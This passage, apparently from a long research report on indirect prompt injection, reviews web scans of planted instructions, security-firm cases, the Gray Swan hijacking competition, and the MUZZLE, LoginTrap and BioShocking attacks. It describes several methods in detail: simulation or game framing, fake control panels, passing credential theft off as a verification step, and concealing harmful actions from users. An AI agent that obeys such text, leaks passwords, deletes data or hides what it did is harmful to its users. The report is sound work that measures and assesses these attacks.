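The case for a broad definition is partly practical. OpenAI argues that detecting a well-developed injection becomes as hard as detecting a lie, so distinguishing the two is of little use to someone designing a filter that can't tell them apart. The distinction may not matter to users either, since someone who loses her savings through a planted recommendation is harmed just as much whether or not the page addressed the assistant. And a seller who can reach the top of a list with a fake review doesn't need to risk being flagged for including an instruction to the assistant.

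A narrow definition makes success rates easier to measure. A tester can check the log to see whether an agent sent a file it had no reason to send. To count how often lies succeed, the tester has to know the truth and decide how much weight a sensible reader would have given the page. Germain and Liu's team avoided that problem only by using made-up topics.

The narrow definition also clarifies who should fix what. A developer can reasonably aim for a model that never takes orders from a page, but can't make every page on the web true. Search services choose sources, moderators remove spam, and publishers answer for what they write. That division isn't perfect. Section 230, a US law, broadly protects technology companies from liability for what their users post, but Germain points out that an assistant's answer comes from the company itself, so the company might be responsible for repeating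 a lie.

OpenAI's argument is about recognising an attack from its text, but the assistant's next action often shows whether the page contained a false claim or an injected instruction. A lie about a hotel can change which hotel an assistant recommends, but it gives the assistant no reason to open the user's inbox. Defences also treat the two differently. For example, CaMeL's fixed plan prevents a page from adding an action but still lets a wrong starting time through. The narrow definition is therefore more useful for judging assistants.

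Under the broad definition, the claim that any page can manipulate an assistant is true but not very informative, because any page can also mislead a person. The tests support it most strongly for subjects that hardly anyone has written about. Under the narrow definition, the Guardian's hidden instruction is evidence for the claim, but Germain's article and Liu and colleagues' posts aren't. Whether the claim holds then depends on how often models obey the instructions people actually put on pages.

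## What is planted on real web pages, and how often models obey it

The instructions people plant on web pages are mostly requests for nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, and models seldom obey them in tests. The best evidence is from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), in which Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and tested a sample of them on 13 models.

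### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The team processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a classifier over so many pages would have cost too much, so the team searched for set phrases. They took phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, then swapped in alternative words, such as "commands" for "instructions", which gave them 3,963 phrases in total.

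The search matched 27,860 passages. Many pages only quote these phrases, in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept a match only if the text served as an instruction to a model. That left 12,075 planted instructions, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The team found another 3,312 cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They searched these services only for servers that matched the phrases, so the extra cases help show what people plant but not how common it is.

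### Who plants instructions, and why

Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions in Common Crawl. People who supply content to someone else's site, such as job adverts, had planted 17.6%, and users writing comments and posts had planted 1.8%. But an operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages by editing one template, so operators have a larger share of instructions than of sites. Users were responsible for the instructions on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. The Comet attack used a comment on somebody else's site, and that route is less unusual when counted by host than by instruction.

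Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by aim. Some have more than one, so the counts add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word millions of times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
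| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Much of this text comes from a dispute between website owners and the companies that crawl their pages. An owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but AI crawlers don't always comply, so some owners retaliate with a line telling them to output rubbish. An assistant that obeyed the line would also return rubbish to a user who only wanted a summary. In recruitment, some candidates plant text telling screening software to give them a perfect score, and some employers plant text in job adverts to catch applicants who let an AI write for them.

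The 13 attempts to steal information make up less than 0.1% of the collection. Another 157 instructions contain commands, such as deleting files or database tables, which could do serious damage if an agent with the necessary access ran them.

People often copy these instructions from each other. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and the most common one, the request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. The team reports that 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task, and suggests that defenders look for this pattern first. The 99% figure is weak evidence about injections in general, because many of the phrases the team searched for tell a model to abandon its task.

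### Where the instructions sit and how long they last

About 70% of the instructions are in parts of a page or server response that browsers never display. More than half of the collection (7,887 instructions) is in HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. The rest of the undisplayed instructions are in code comments, metadata, and the structured data that describes a page to search engines. If an assistant's tool gives the model only a page's readable text, it discards the headers, so most of the collection fails the second condition because it never enters the assistant's context.

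The remaining 4,608 instructions were in ordinary page elements. When the team loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of the instructions as hidden and only 236 as visible. Site owners had made the text almost the same colour as the background, covered it, placed it outside the visible area or shrunk it to nothing. The team's test for hidden text was fairly loose. It included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, a common minimum in accessibility guidelines, and people can often read grey text below that ratio.

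To find out how long instructions last, the team looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had a planted instruction three months before October 2025, 77% six months before, and 66% a year before. These figures exaggerate how long a typical instruction lasts, because the sample included only instructions still online in October, which excludes, for example, one planted in March and removed in May. By the following January, 34% of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone, although some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page.

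### How often models obeyed

The team removed duplicate instructions, chose one page for each remaining instruction, and drew 100 of those pages at random. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in each of four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read every response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction. Models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

The page representation made a large difference. The last column below leaves out the runs that ended in an error:

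| Representation | What the model receives | Obeyed | Errors | Obeyed, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | The page's source, with tags, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as the browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

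Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, obeyed in 4.2% of runs overall and 8.0% of runs on plain text. The rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones, and 0.6% for closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run.

The 0.6% average for closed models comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, which obeyed in five of 800 runs. All five must have been on plain text, because the two models obeyed in at least 2.4% of their 200 plain-text runs, which means at least five. The average is therefore too low for an assistant that reads plain text and too high for one that reads snapshots. The experiment included no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

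The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German, much as Mozilla's Tabstack did in Brave's test. In most runs the models neither obeyed the instruction nor mentioned it.

### Why stripping the markup raises compliance

A site owner might hide a sentence between two paragraphs about gardening by using white text on a white background. A model that receives the HTML also receives the styling code, which shows that readers weren't meant to see the sentence. If software strips the markup first, the sentence looks like any other part of the article. This fits the earlier evidence that models judge where text came from partly by its style, since plain text removes most of the other clues.

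However, the low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading. Both are much longer than plain text and often exceeded what a model could take in. A model that fails before it writes anything hasn't resisted the injection. Leaving out these errors raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%, so they can't explain most of the gap with plain text. But the small models were the most likely both to fail on long pages and to obey injections, so the HTML rate might have been higher still if they had been able to read everything.

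Snapshots give a cleaner comparison, because they caused few errors and still had a rate of 1.1%. But some of the difference may exist because the model never received some of the instructions. A snapshot describes the page as a browser renders it, so it may leave out some hidden text. Plain text leaves out headers, so if any of the 100 instructions were in headers, models obeyed more than 3.9% of those that reached them in plain text.

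Developers still have good reasons to use plain text. It is shorter, so it takes less processing, and it caused errors in fewer than 1% of runs.

### How often an assistant would meet one

The counts from Common Crawl allow a rough estimate of exposure:

9,676 affected pages ÷ 1.2 billion pages ≈ 8 per million

An assistant that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet an affected page about once every four months. If it obeyed 3.9% of the instructions it met, it would obey one roughly every nine years, and would then most likely produce some nonsense. If the search had found only a tenth of the affected pages, the assistant would meet one about every 12 days. On these figures, traps for AI agents are still very rare on the open web, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

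An assistant's exposure depends on which sites it visits. The team found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job listings, shopping and web hosting had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites. Because all 9,676 pages are on 285 hosts, many people's assistants may never open one, but an assistant used to go through job adverts could open several in a week.

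The estimate doesn't apply to a targeted attacker, who chooses the page. The attacker can send a particular person a link, or leave a comment on a page she is about to read. The chance that her assistant opens an affected page then rises from 8 in a million to nearly 100%, however few other pages on the web are affected. The 3.9% wouldn't apply either, because skilled attackers write for a particular assistant and succeed far more often than these mostly static lines do.

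An attacker can also keep a page out of the count by showing the instruction only to AI software, because Common Crawl would then save a version without it. Tenable hid an instruction this way in its test of ChatGPT.

### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google published a search that also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2–3 billion pages. Google first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

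Google found much the same mixture as Khodayari's team. Some pages contained pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Others gave what Google calls helpful guidance, asking for summaries of the page to include relevant context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in one case with an elaborate text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their time and computing power.

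A small number of pages contained injections meant to steal data or delete files from anyone whose assistant read them. Google thought most of these came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and it found no significant use of the advanced methods for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025. Attackers could have copied those methods, so the lack of significant use suggests that few serious criminals were putting injections on ordinary web pages at the time.

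Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work.

### Cases from security companies

Palo Alto Networks (through its research team, Unit 42), Forcepoint and Zscaler have published individual cases. All three sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about such attacks, but their examples still show what the malicious minority looks like.

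Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 12 cases. Some try to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. The strongest evidence of criminal intent is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, which contains 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. A joke is unlikely, because the attackers hid the text in several ways, encoded some of it, repeated it in several languages, and labelled the techniques in the page's code. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an ad checker in actual use.

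Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the attacker seems to want, so a single line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads or obeys it. Across everything the team detected, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Attackers most often left the text in plain view (37.8%). Khodayari's team found far less visible text, which shows how much such figures depend on where researchers look and what they count as hidden.

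Unit 42's article also includes a notice instructing AI agents to treat its contents as educational and not to follow its links. A raw count of instructions to models on web pages would include harmless ones like this, so it is a poor measure of attacks.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Forcepoint, April 2026) includes the same $5,000 PayPal instruction on one of the same sites, so adding the companies' totals together would count some cases twice. Other pages contain instructions to write a poem about corn, or to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". Sewani classes one page as an attempt to steal secret keys, but it also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Its author may just have wanted to stop contestants from cheating.

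Sewani thinks the shared templates suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari's team found even more repetition, but warns that its data doesn't show coordination. People copying a line from each other's websites would produce the same pattern.

The two campaigns that Zscaler reported in the summer look more like ordinary crime. Zscaler says in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that it has observed malicious sites impersonating legitimate services to manipulate AI agents. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. An Infosecurity Magazine article with the same title reports that the site told coding agents they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to pay into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The site also tried to cheat human developers. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the attacker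 to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites, some of which asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models that the fake site was the authoritative one.

Zscaler then ran its own agent on these sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. This is a share of models, so it isn't comparable with the 3.9% of runs in Khodayari's experiment, but it shows that text written by real criminals can make some models spend money.

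### Attempts and confirmed harm

Nearly all of this evidence concerns attempts. The two scans counted text on pages, and the companies' case reports describe the instructions in that text. Models did obey in Khodayari's runs and Zscaler's test, but the researchers had set up those situations themselves. None of these sources names a person who lost money or data because an assistant obeyed an instruction on a web page. Such losses may still have happened without being reported, because a victim might not know why a payment left her account, and a company that did know might not disclose it.

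Retellings often blur the difference between planting an instruction and getting a model to obey it. AI News (2026) claimed in its report on Google's scan that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", although Google had described attempts and thought the destructive one it showed was unlikely to succeed. Sewani writes that a real-world action executes in all ten cases, and Forcepoint elsewhere calls them "working attacks", but the case descriptions don't show any assistant obeying.

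Reports of the Zscaler payments changed in a similar way. Cyber Security News correctly says that agents made them in controlled testing. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated. Anyone counting incidents from such a database could easily count a laboratory test as a theft.

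### What the searches miss

Khodayari's team searched for set phrases and notes that this method can miss subtle or disguised wording, injections in languages other than English, and anything inside an image. Its count is therefore a minimum. The compliance rates it reports may also be too low, because developers can train a model to recognise the same phrases that researchers search for. An injection written like a routine office note would escape the search and might well fool the model.

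Social media is largely absent from Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login or turn crawlers away. Strangers write most of the text on social media. Google says people have seen injections there and plans a separate study of them.

Finally, Khodayari's runs tested models on a single summary and didn't test whole agents. A commercial assistant may have filters that would remove the planted text, or standing instructions that make the model more careful. But an agent that works through dozens of pages has more chances to go wrong, and the runs can't show whether a model that obeyed in its summary would also click, send or pay. Zscaler's test comes closer because its agent could make payments, but Zscaler built that agent for the test, and people's own assistants may behave differently.

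## How often determined attackers succeed, and whether their attacks work on other assistants

The planted instructions that Khodayari's team found are mostly fixed text, but a determined attacker watches how a model responds and tries again. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), and all 13 models were hijacked at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and also tests whether attacks that work on one model work on the others.

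Researchers say an attack "transfers" when it works on a model or task other than its original target. Transfer matters because "any assistant is affected" can mean that somebody could find an attack for each assistant, or that a single page could be used to attack them all.

### A competition with 41 scenarios

The competition lasted three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, and the participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read next. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant controlled the comment in another person's review of the same product, and had to make the assistant post one star while telling the user it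 had posted five.

An attack generally had to pass two tests:

1. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the one the participant was trying to cause.
2. A language model read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with 7 as the threshold. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the reply gave the user no sign of the injection or the harmful action.

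Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. Gray Swan included concealment because users tend to read an agent's final reply rather than the long record of its actions.

The concealment test lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the concealment test, so its overall rate was 8.5%. The most resistant models carried out the action in 1–3% of attempts, and 24–46% of those passed. A study that counts every harmful action, concealed or not, will therefore report higher rates for the same models.

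Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have similar scores on a difficult science test, but Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more.

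A model can also resist nearly every attempt and still fail in many scenarios once enough people try. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios from the main rounds.

### A steady yield

Participants succeeded about once in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and once in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each model, the success rate stayed fairly stable as attempts accumulated. It should have fallen if the models had only a few weaknesses and participants had already found them.

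But participants could have kept up a steady rate partly by reusing old attacks. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words in a successful text to suit another scenario and score again. Successes on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, came faster for a while between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, perhaps because somebody had found a good template. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mostly reflect what a small group could do.

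### From one model to another

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It ran each attack once against all 13 models and two others, leaving out the screenshot scenarios for models that can't process images. The user's request, the agent's tools and the planted text stayed the same across models.

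The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL (an open model from Alibaba), 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than the competition's because every attack had already worked on at least one model, in some cases the same model it was tested on again. Of the 2,679 attacks, 44 had already worked on Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked on it again. About 67 attacks worked on Opus 4.5 in total, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 worked, or 1.7%.

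The results depend strongly on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

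Attacks that succeeded against resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was seldom true. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that, to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models.

The choice of scenarios may explain some of the pattern. Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of them, and every model may be easiest to fool in those same scenarios. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which would make attacks on different models more alike. And 44 is a small sample. Still, the pattern appears across most of the models, so it probably isn't specific to the Opus attacks.

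An attacker who doesn't know which assistant will read a page can test attacks on the most resistant model available, since an attack that beats that model has a good chance of working on the others. An attack developed on a free open model may fail on the assistants that most people use.

Gray Swan's transfer test included 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen, an open model. Gray Swan published 95 that failed on every closed model, so success against an open model can be poor evidence that an attack will work on commercial assistants. If those 95 were the only ones that failed on every closed model, the other two-thirds worked on at least one. Some of the 95 might also succeed on a second try, because Gray Swan ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks fail when repeated even on the model they first beat.

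### Templates that worked widely

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The participant told the agent that everything around it was a simulation, then presented a fake control panel with instructions for it to follow. The next most widespread group used a template that imitates a formal document replacing the agent's existing rules, and worked in eight scenarios on five models.

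The paper overstates its evidence when it calls these attacks universal. The 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The participant also changed a sentence or a few words between versions. The result shows that one idea, slightly reworded, can work on models from several companies, but not that one fixed text on a page could hijack any assistant that reads it.

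The competition therefore supports the claim that any assistant is affected, in the sense that determined people can find some attack that works on each one. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, including the best-trained ones. The competition gives little support to the idea that one page could successfully attack them all, since even attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 failed 19–56% of the time on other models.

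### Conditions that favoured the attackers

Participants knew things that a stranger writing a comment on a web page wouldn't. They saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could see some of the agent's tools in use. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. In the transfer test, 30% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it used extended reasoning and 35% when it didn't. Gray Swan also had companies turn off any filters they normally run around their models.

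For these reasons Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But that limit excludes attackers whose pages lead to other pages, which lets them build up a deception gradually. A very skilled attacker would also do better than the average participant, and so could exceed 3.2%.

Only some of the scenarios resemble browsing. The computer-use scenarios used screenshots of simple web interfaces, with the injection in places such as sidebars and advertisements, and some of the tool-use scenarios involved text such as product reviews. The coding scenarios mostly used files and comments in software projects. Attack success rates were 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

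Several companies whose models were tested helped with the competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and its models performed best. Participants saw the models under random names, so they are unlikely to have deliberately favoured any of them.

All the models date from 2025. Of the attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the transfer test, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can be much harder to beat. Gray Swan held further competitions in early 2026, and OpenAI's estimate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is based on attacks from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same rate in the earlier competition, but that was for a single attempt, whereas Astra had to resist 15.

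### Attacks that adapt to a web agent

Gray Swan's participants only had to influence an agent's next turn. An attack on a web agent may have to survive many steps, because the agent has to find the right page, fill in a form and confirm the action. Syros and colleagues built their program MUZZLE to look for attacks that work from beginning to end. They tested it on working copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-advertising site and a database manager, all in a closed network:

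1. MUZZLE gives the agent an ordinary task, such as replying to an open issue in a software project, and records what it reads and does. It also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal directly, to learn the necessary steps.
2. A model ranks the places where an attacker could add text, based on how likely the agent is to read them and how much text they can hold.
3. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again to see what surrounds the placeholder in the context. It then rewrites the instruction until the underlying model starts to leave its task.
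4. It plants the finished text and runs the whole agent. If the agent never sees the text, MUZZLE tries another place. If the agent sees the text and ignores it, MUZZLE changes the wording.

An attack counted as a full success only if the agent completed the harmful goal, such as deleting the user's account, and a person checked each success. MUZZLE found 44 successful attacks across experiments totaling 100 runs. One run can include several rewrites, so the success rate per attempt isn't 44%.

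The tests used two open-source agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. On the forum, GPT-4o took up the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs but completed it in only seven, because it often went back to the user's task, especially before doing something irreversible. GPT-4.1 took it up in only ten runs but completed it in all of them. A model that is easier to distract can therefore be less likely to do serious harm.

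With GPT-4o, MUZZLE succeeded most often at stealing the user's password. The model resisted direct requests for it, so MUZZLE described the theft as a verification step in the user's task and sent the agent to a fake login page. The agent gave up the password in four of five runs. In another test, the user's task had nothing to do with the database, but text on the classifieds site sent the agent to the separate database manager, where it logged in with stored credentials. It deleted the table of orders in two of five runs.

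These agents had no dedicated defences against injection, and their models are old, so we can infer little from the results about ChatGPT or Claude today. Syros and colleagues also ran nine published detectors over recorded pages containing MUZZLE's text. One detector caught 90% of the contaminated pages but also flagged 98% of the clean ones. Of the detectors that raised few false alarms, the best caught 32% of the contaminated pages. MUZZLE hadn't written its text to evade any of the detectors.

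The team reported the attacks to the makers of Browser Use and Agent-E, but neither had responded by June 16, 2026. It did not report them to OpenAI or Alibaba, reasoning that both already study injection as a known weakness of such agents.

### A login page that works on many agents

Unlike MUZZLE's attacker, the attacker in *LoginTrap* can't practise on the agent and doesn't know the user's task. The attacker clones a real web page and adds a pop-up, worded to fit the page, saying that the visitor has to log in to continue. The pop-up leads to a fake login page that asks for personal details.

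GPT-4o writes the pop-up's text from a summary of the page. Two test models, one of which is given an extra warning about suspicious instructions, then predict what an agent would do. If both predict a click on the login button, the attacker keeps the text. Otherwise, GPT-4o revises it. The experiment used 80 cloned pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as searching for information or comparing products. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through and entered the invented private details that the researchers had given it as background.

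*LoginTrap* tested the Browser Use agent with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average across the four models, 93% of runs led to the fake login page and 86% to a leak. With each model, every page produced at least one leak within nine attempts. With GPT-4o as the model, the success rate averaged 79% across three agents (Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern), with a range of 68–89%. Warnings in the agent's instructions and checks on its actions reduced the leaks but did not stop them. The paper mentions no response from any developer.

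The 86% is far higher than Gray Swan's 3.2%, but the experiments measured different things. Gray Swan counted every failed draft as an attempt, while *LoginTrap* filtered its drafts before testing them on the agents. Its agents also didn't have to conceal anything, and its attacker controlled the whole page. The 86% applies only once the user is already on a cloned site.

It is also debatable whether this is prompt injection. Websites often do require a login, so an agent that believes the pop-up has accepted a false claim about the site, as a person might. Under the narrow definition, much of this is phishing. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its security, also separates prompt injection from deceptive page design. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that research on these browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked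 scams that criminals designed for people. It presents such scams as reproducible attacks that become more dangerous when an agent carries out the steps.

*LoginTrap* recommends that agents check whether the user's task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. This would help against both phishing and injection, because a task such as comparing hotel prices seldom requires a password.

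### Six commercial products and a game

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX reported an attack it calls BioShocking, in which a web page persuades an agent that it is playing a game. LayerX tested the attack on six products that people use and says it worked on all of them. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* lists the products as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

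Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* describes how the agent solves a rigged puzzle and the page then tells it to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects to the user's work account on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the agent copies SSH credentials, which programmers use to log in to other computers. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials. None of the six agents objected, and they treated the theft as winning the game.

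According to LayerX, quoted by SecurityWeek, an agent that accepts the game follows the game's rules instead of real-world safety rules. The agent must also have access to the user's accounts for the attack to work.

The six-out-of-six result shows that the method could work at least once on each product, but not how often it would succeed. LayerX, like Gray Swan, sells security services.

OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and the three smaller companies did not respond. LayerX advises companies to require confirmation for sensitive actions, check the context in which an agent is acting, and limit what it can do.

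In August another security company, Zenity, demonstrated hidden instructions that hijacked five browsing products: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Callahan reports in *PleaseFix* that the attack required no click from the user and that some companies declined to patch it. LayerX's six products also included Atlas, Comet and Claude, so Zenity's demonstration adds only two new ones.

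### What carries over and what needs refitting

The general approach of an attack seems to carry over best to other assistants. Gray Swan's most widespread template told agents that they were in a simulation, and LayerX's page told them that they were in a game. Between them, these versions of the same idea worked on nine models and six products. MUZZLE and *LoginTrap* both got agents to give up private details by presenting a login as a necessary step in the task. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies in the competition and worked against Claude, GPT and open models, but it succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts.

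An attack's exact wording carries over less reliably. In Gray Swan's test, an attack could work unchanged on another model, but the task and tools stayed the same. An instruction to call a particular email tool may do nothing to an agent without that tool. The most effective approaches also mostly differed between tool use, coding and computer use. These results can't show how well an attack would transfer between two commercial assistants with different tools and filters.

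MUZZLE provides the clearest evidence of how much refitting can help. Syros and colleagues compared its text with a fixed template from an earlier benchmark, WASP, using ten runs on each of three sites. MUZZLE's text achieved the attacker's goal in 87% of runs, compared with 20% for the template. The comparison is biased towards MUZZLE, because the team chose goals that it had already achieved. But in a separate test on the code-hosting site, MUZZLE's text succeeded twice in the place MUZZLE had chosen, while neither the template nor a plain instruction had any effect there in five runs.

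Attackers also have to adapt where they place the text. When the team put it in an issue's title instead of a comment, every version failed because the title was too short to hold it. On the forum, new posts moved down the page before the agent reached them, so replies to existing posts worked better.

*LoginTrap* needed less adapting. It adjusted its text to each page but not to the user's task, the model or the agent, and still worked on four models and three agents. This may be because websites so often ask visitors to log in. An instruction to delete a database, by contrast, needs a convincing reason, which usually has to fit what the agent is doing.

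An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) points out that software first turns a page into a set of elements from which the model can choose. If the attacker's button isn't in that set, the agent can't click on it, even if the page has fooled the model. An attacker who adapts the attack to the software may then succeed without making the page any more deceptive. The paper argues that low success rates in earlier tests don't show that web agents are robust.

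Adapting an attack can be quick. One successful MUZZLE run on the forum took about 15 minutes, including resetting the test site. An attacker who owns a site doesn't need one text that works on every assistant, because the site can show each assistant a different version, using the method Tenable tried on ChatGPT.

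## What a single test can and cannot show

Suppose a woman adds a line to a web page about bicycle repair, telling any AI assistant that reads it to end its answer with the word "marigold". She gives one assistant the page's address and asks for a summary. The assistant correctly explains how to mend a puncture, then adds "marigold". She posts a screenshot as proof that any URL can hijack an AI.

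In her test, the assistant almost certainly opened the page, received the planted line and obeyed it, because the word doesn't belong in a summary about punctures. So three of the four conditions for an attack held at least once, for that page, request and version of the assistant. The fourth was hardly tested, because a stray word does no harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof". It can reveal an unknown failure, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

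The screenshot doesn't show whether the assistant would say "marigold" if she asked again, whether the same line would work on a page about mortgages, or whether another assistant would obey it. It also doesn't show that this assistant would obey an instruction to forward her email, since a model may follow a silly instruction but refuse a harmful one.

### One success

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with a result. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the equations for a common version called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For one success in one try, they give a range of 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes rates below 2.5% because they would make a success on the first try too unlikely, but one success can't rule out any higher rate.

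Ruling out very low rates is still useful. If a developer had reported a rate of 0.5%, a success on the first try would have had a one-in-200 chance, which would be good reason to doubt that the figure applied to the page and set-up tested.

But this reasoning works only if she would also have told people about a failure. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and 100 people each try once. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

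1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%

If people post only their successful attempts, readers may well see one success in one try for an attack that nearly always fails.

### One failure

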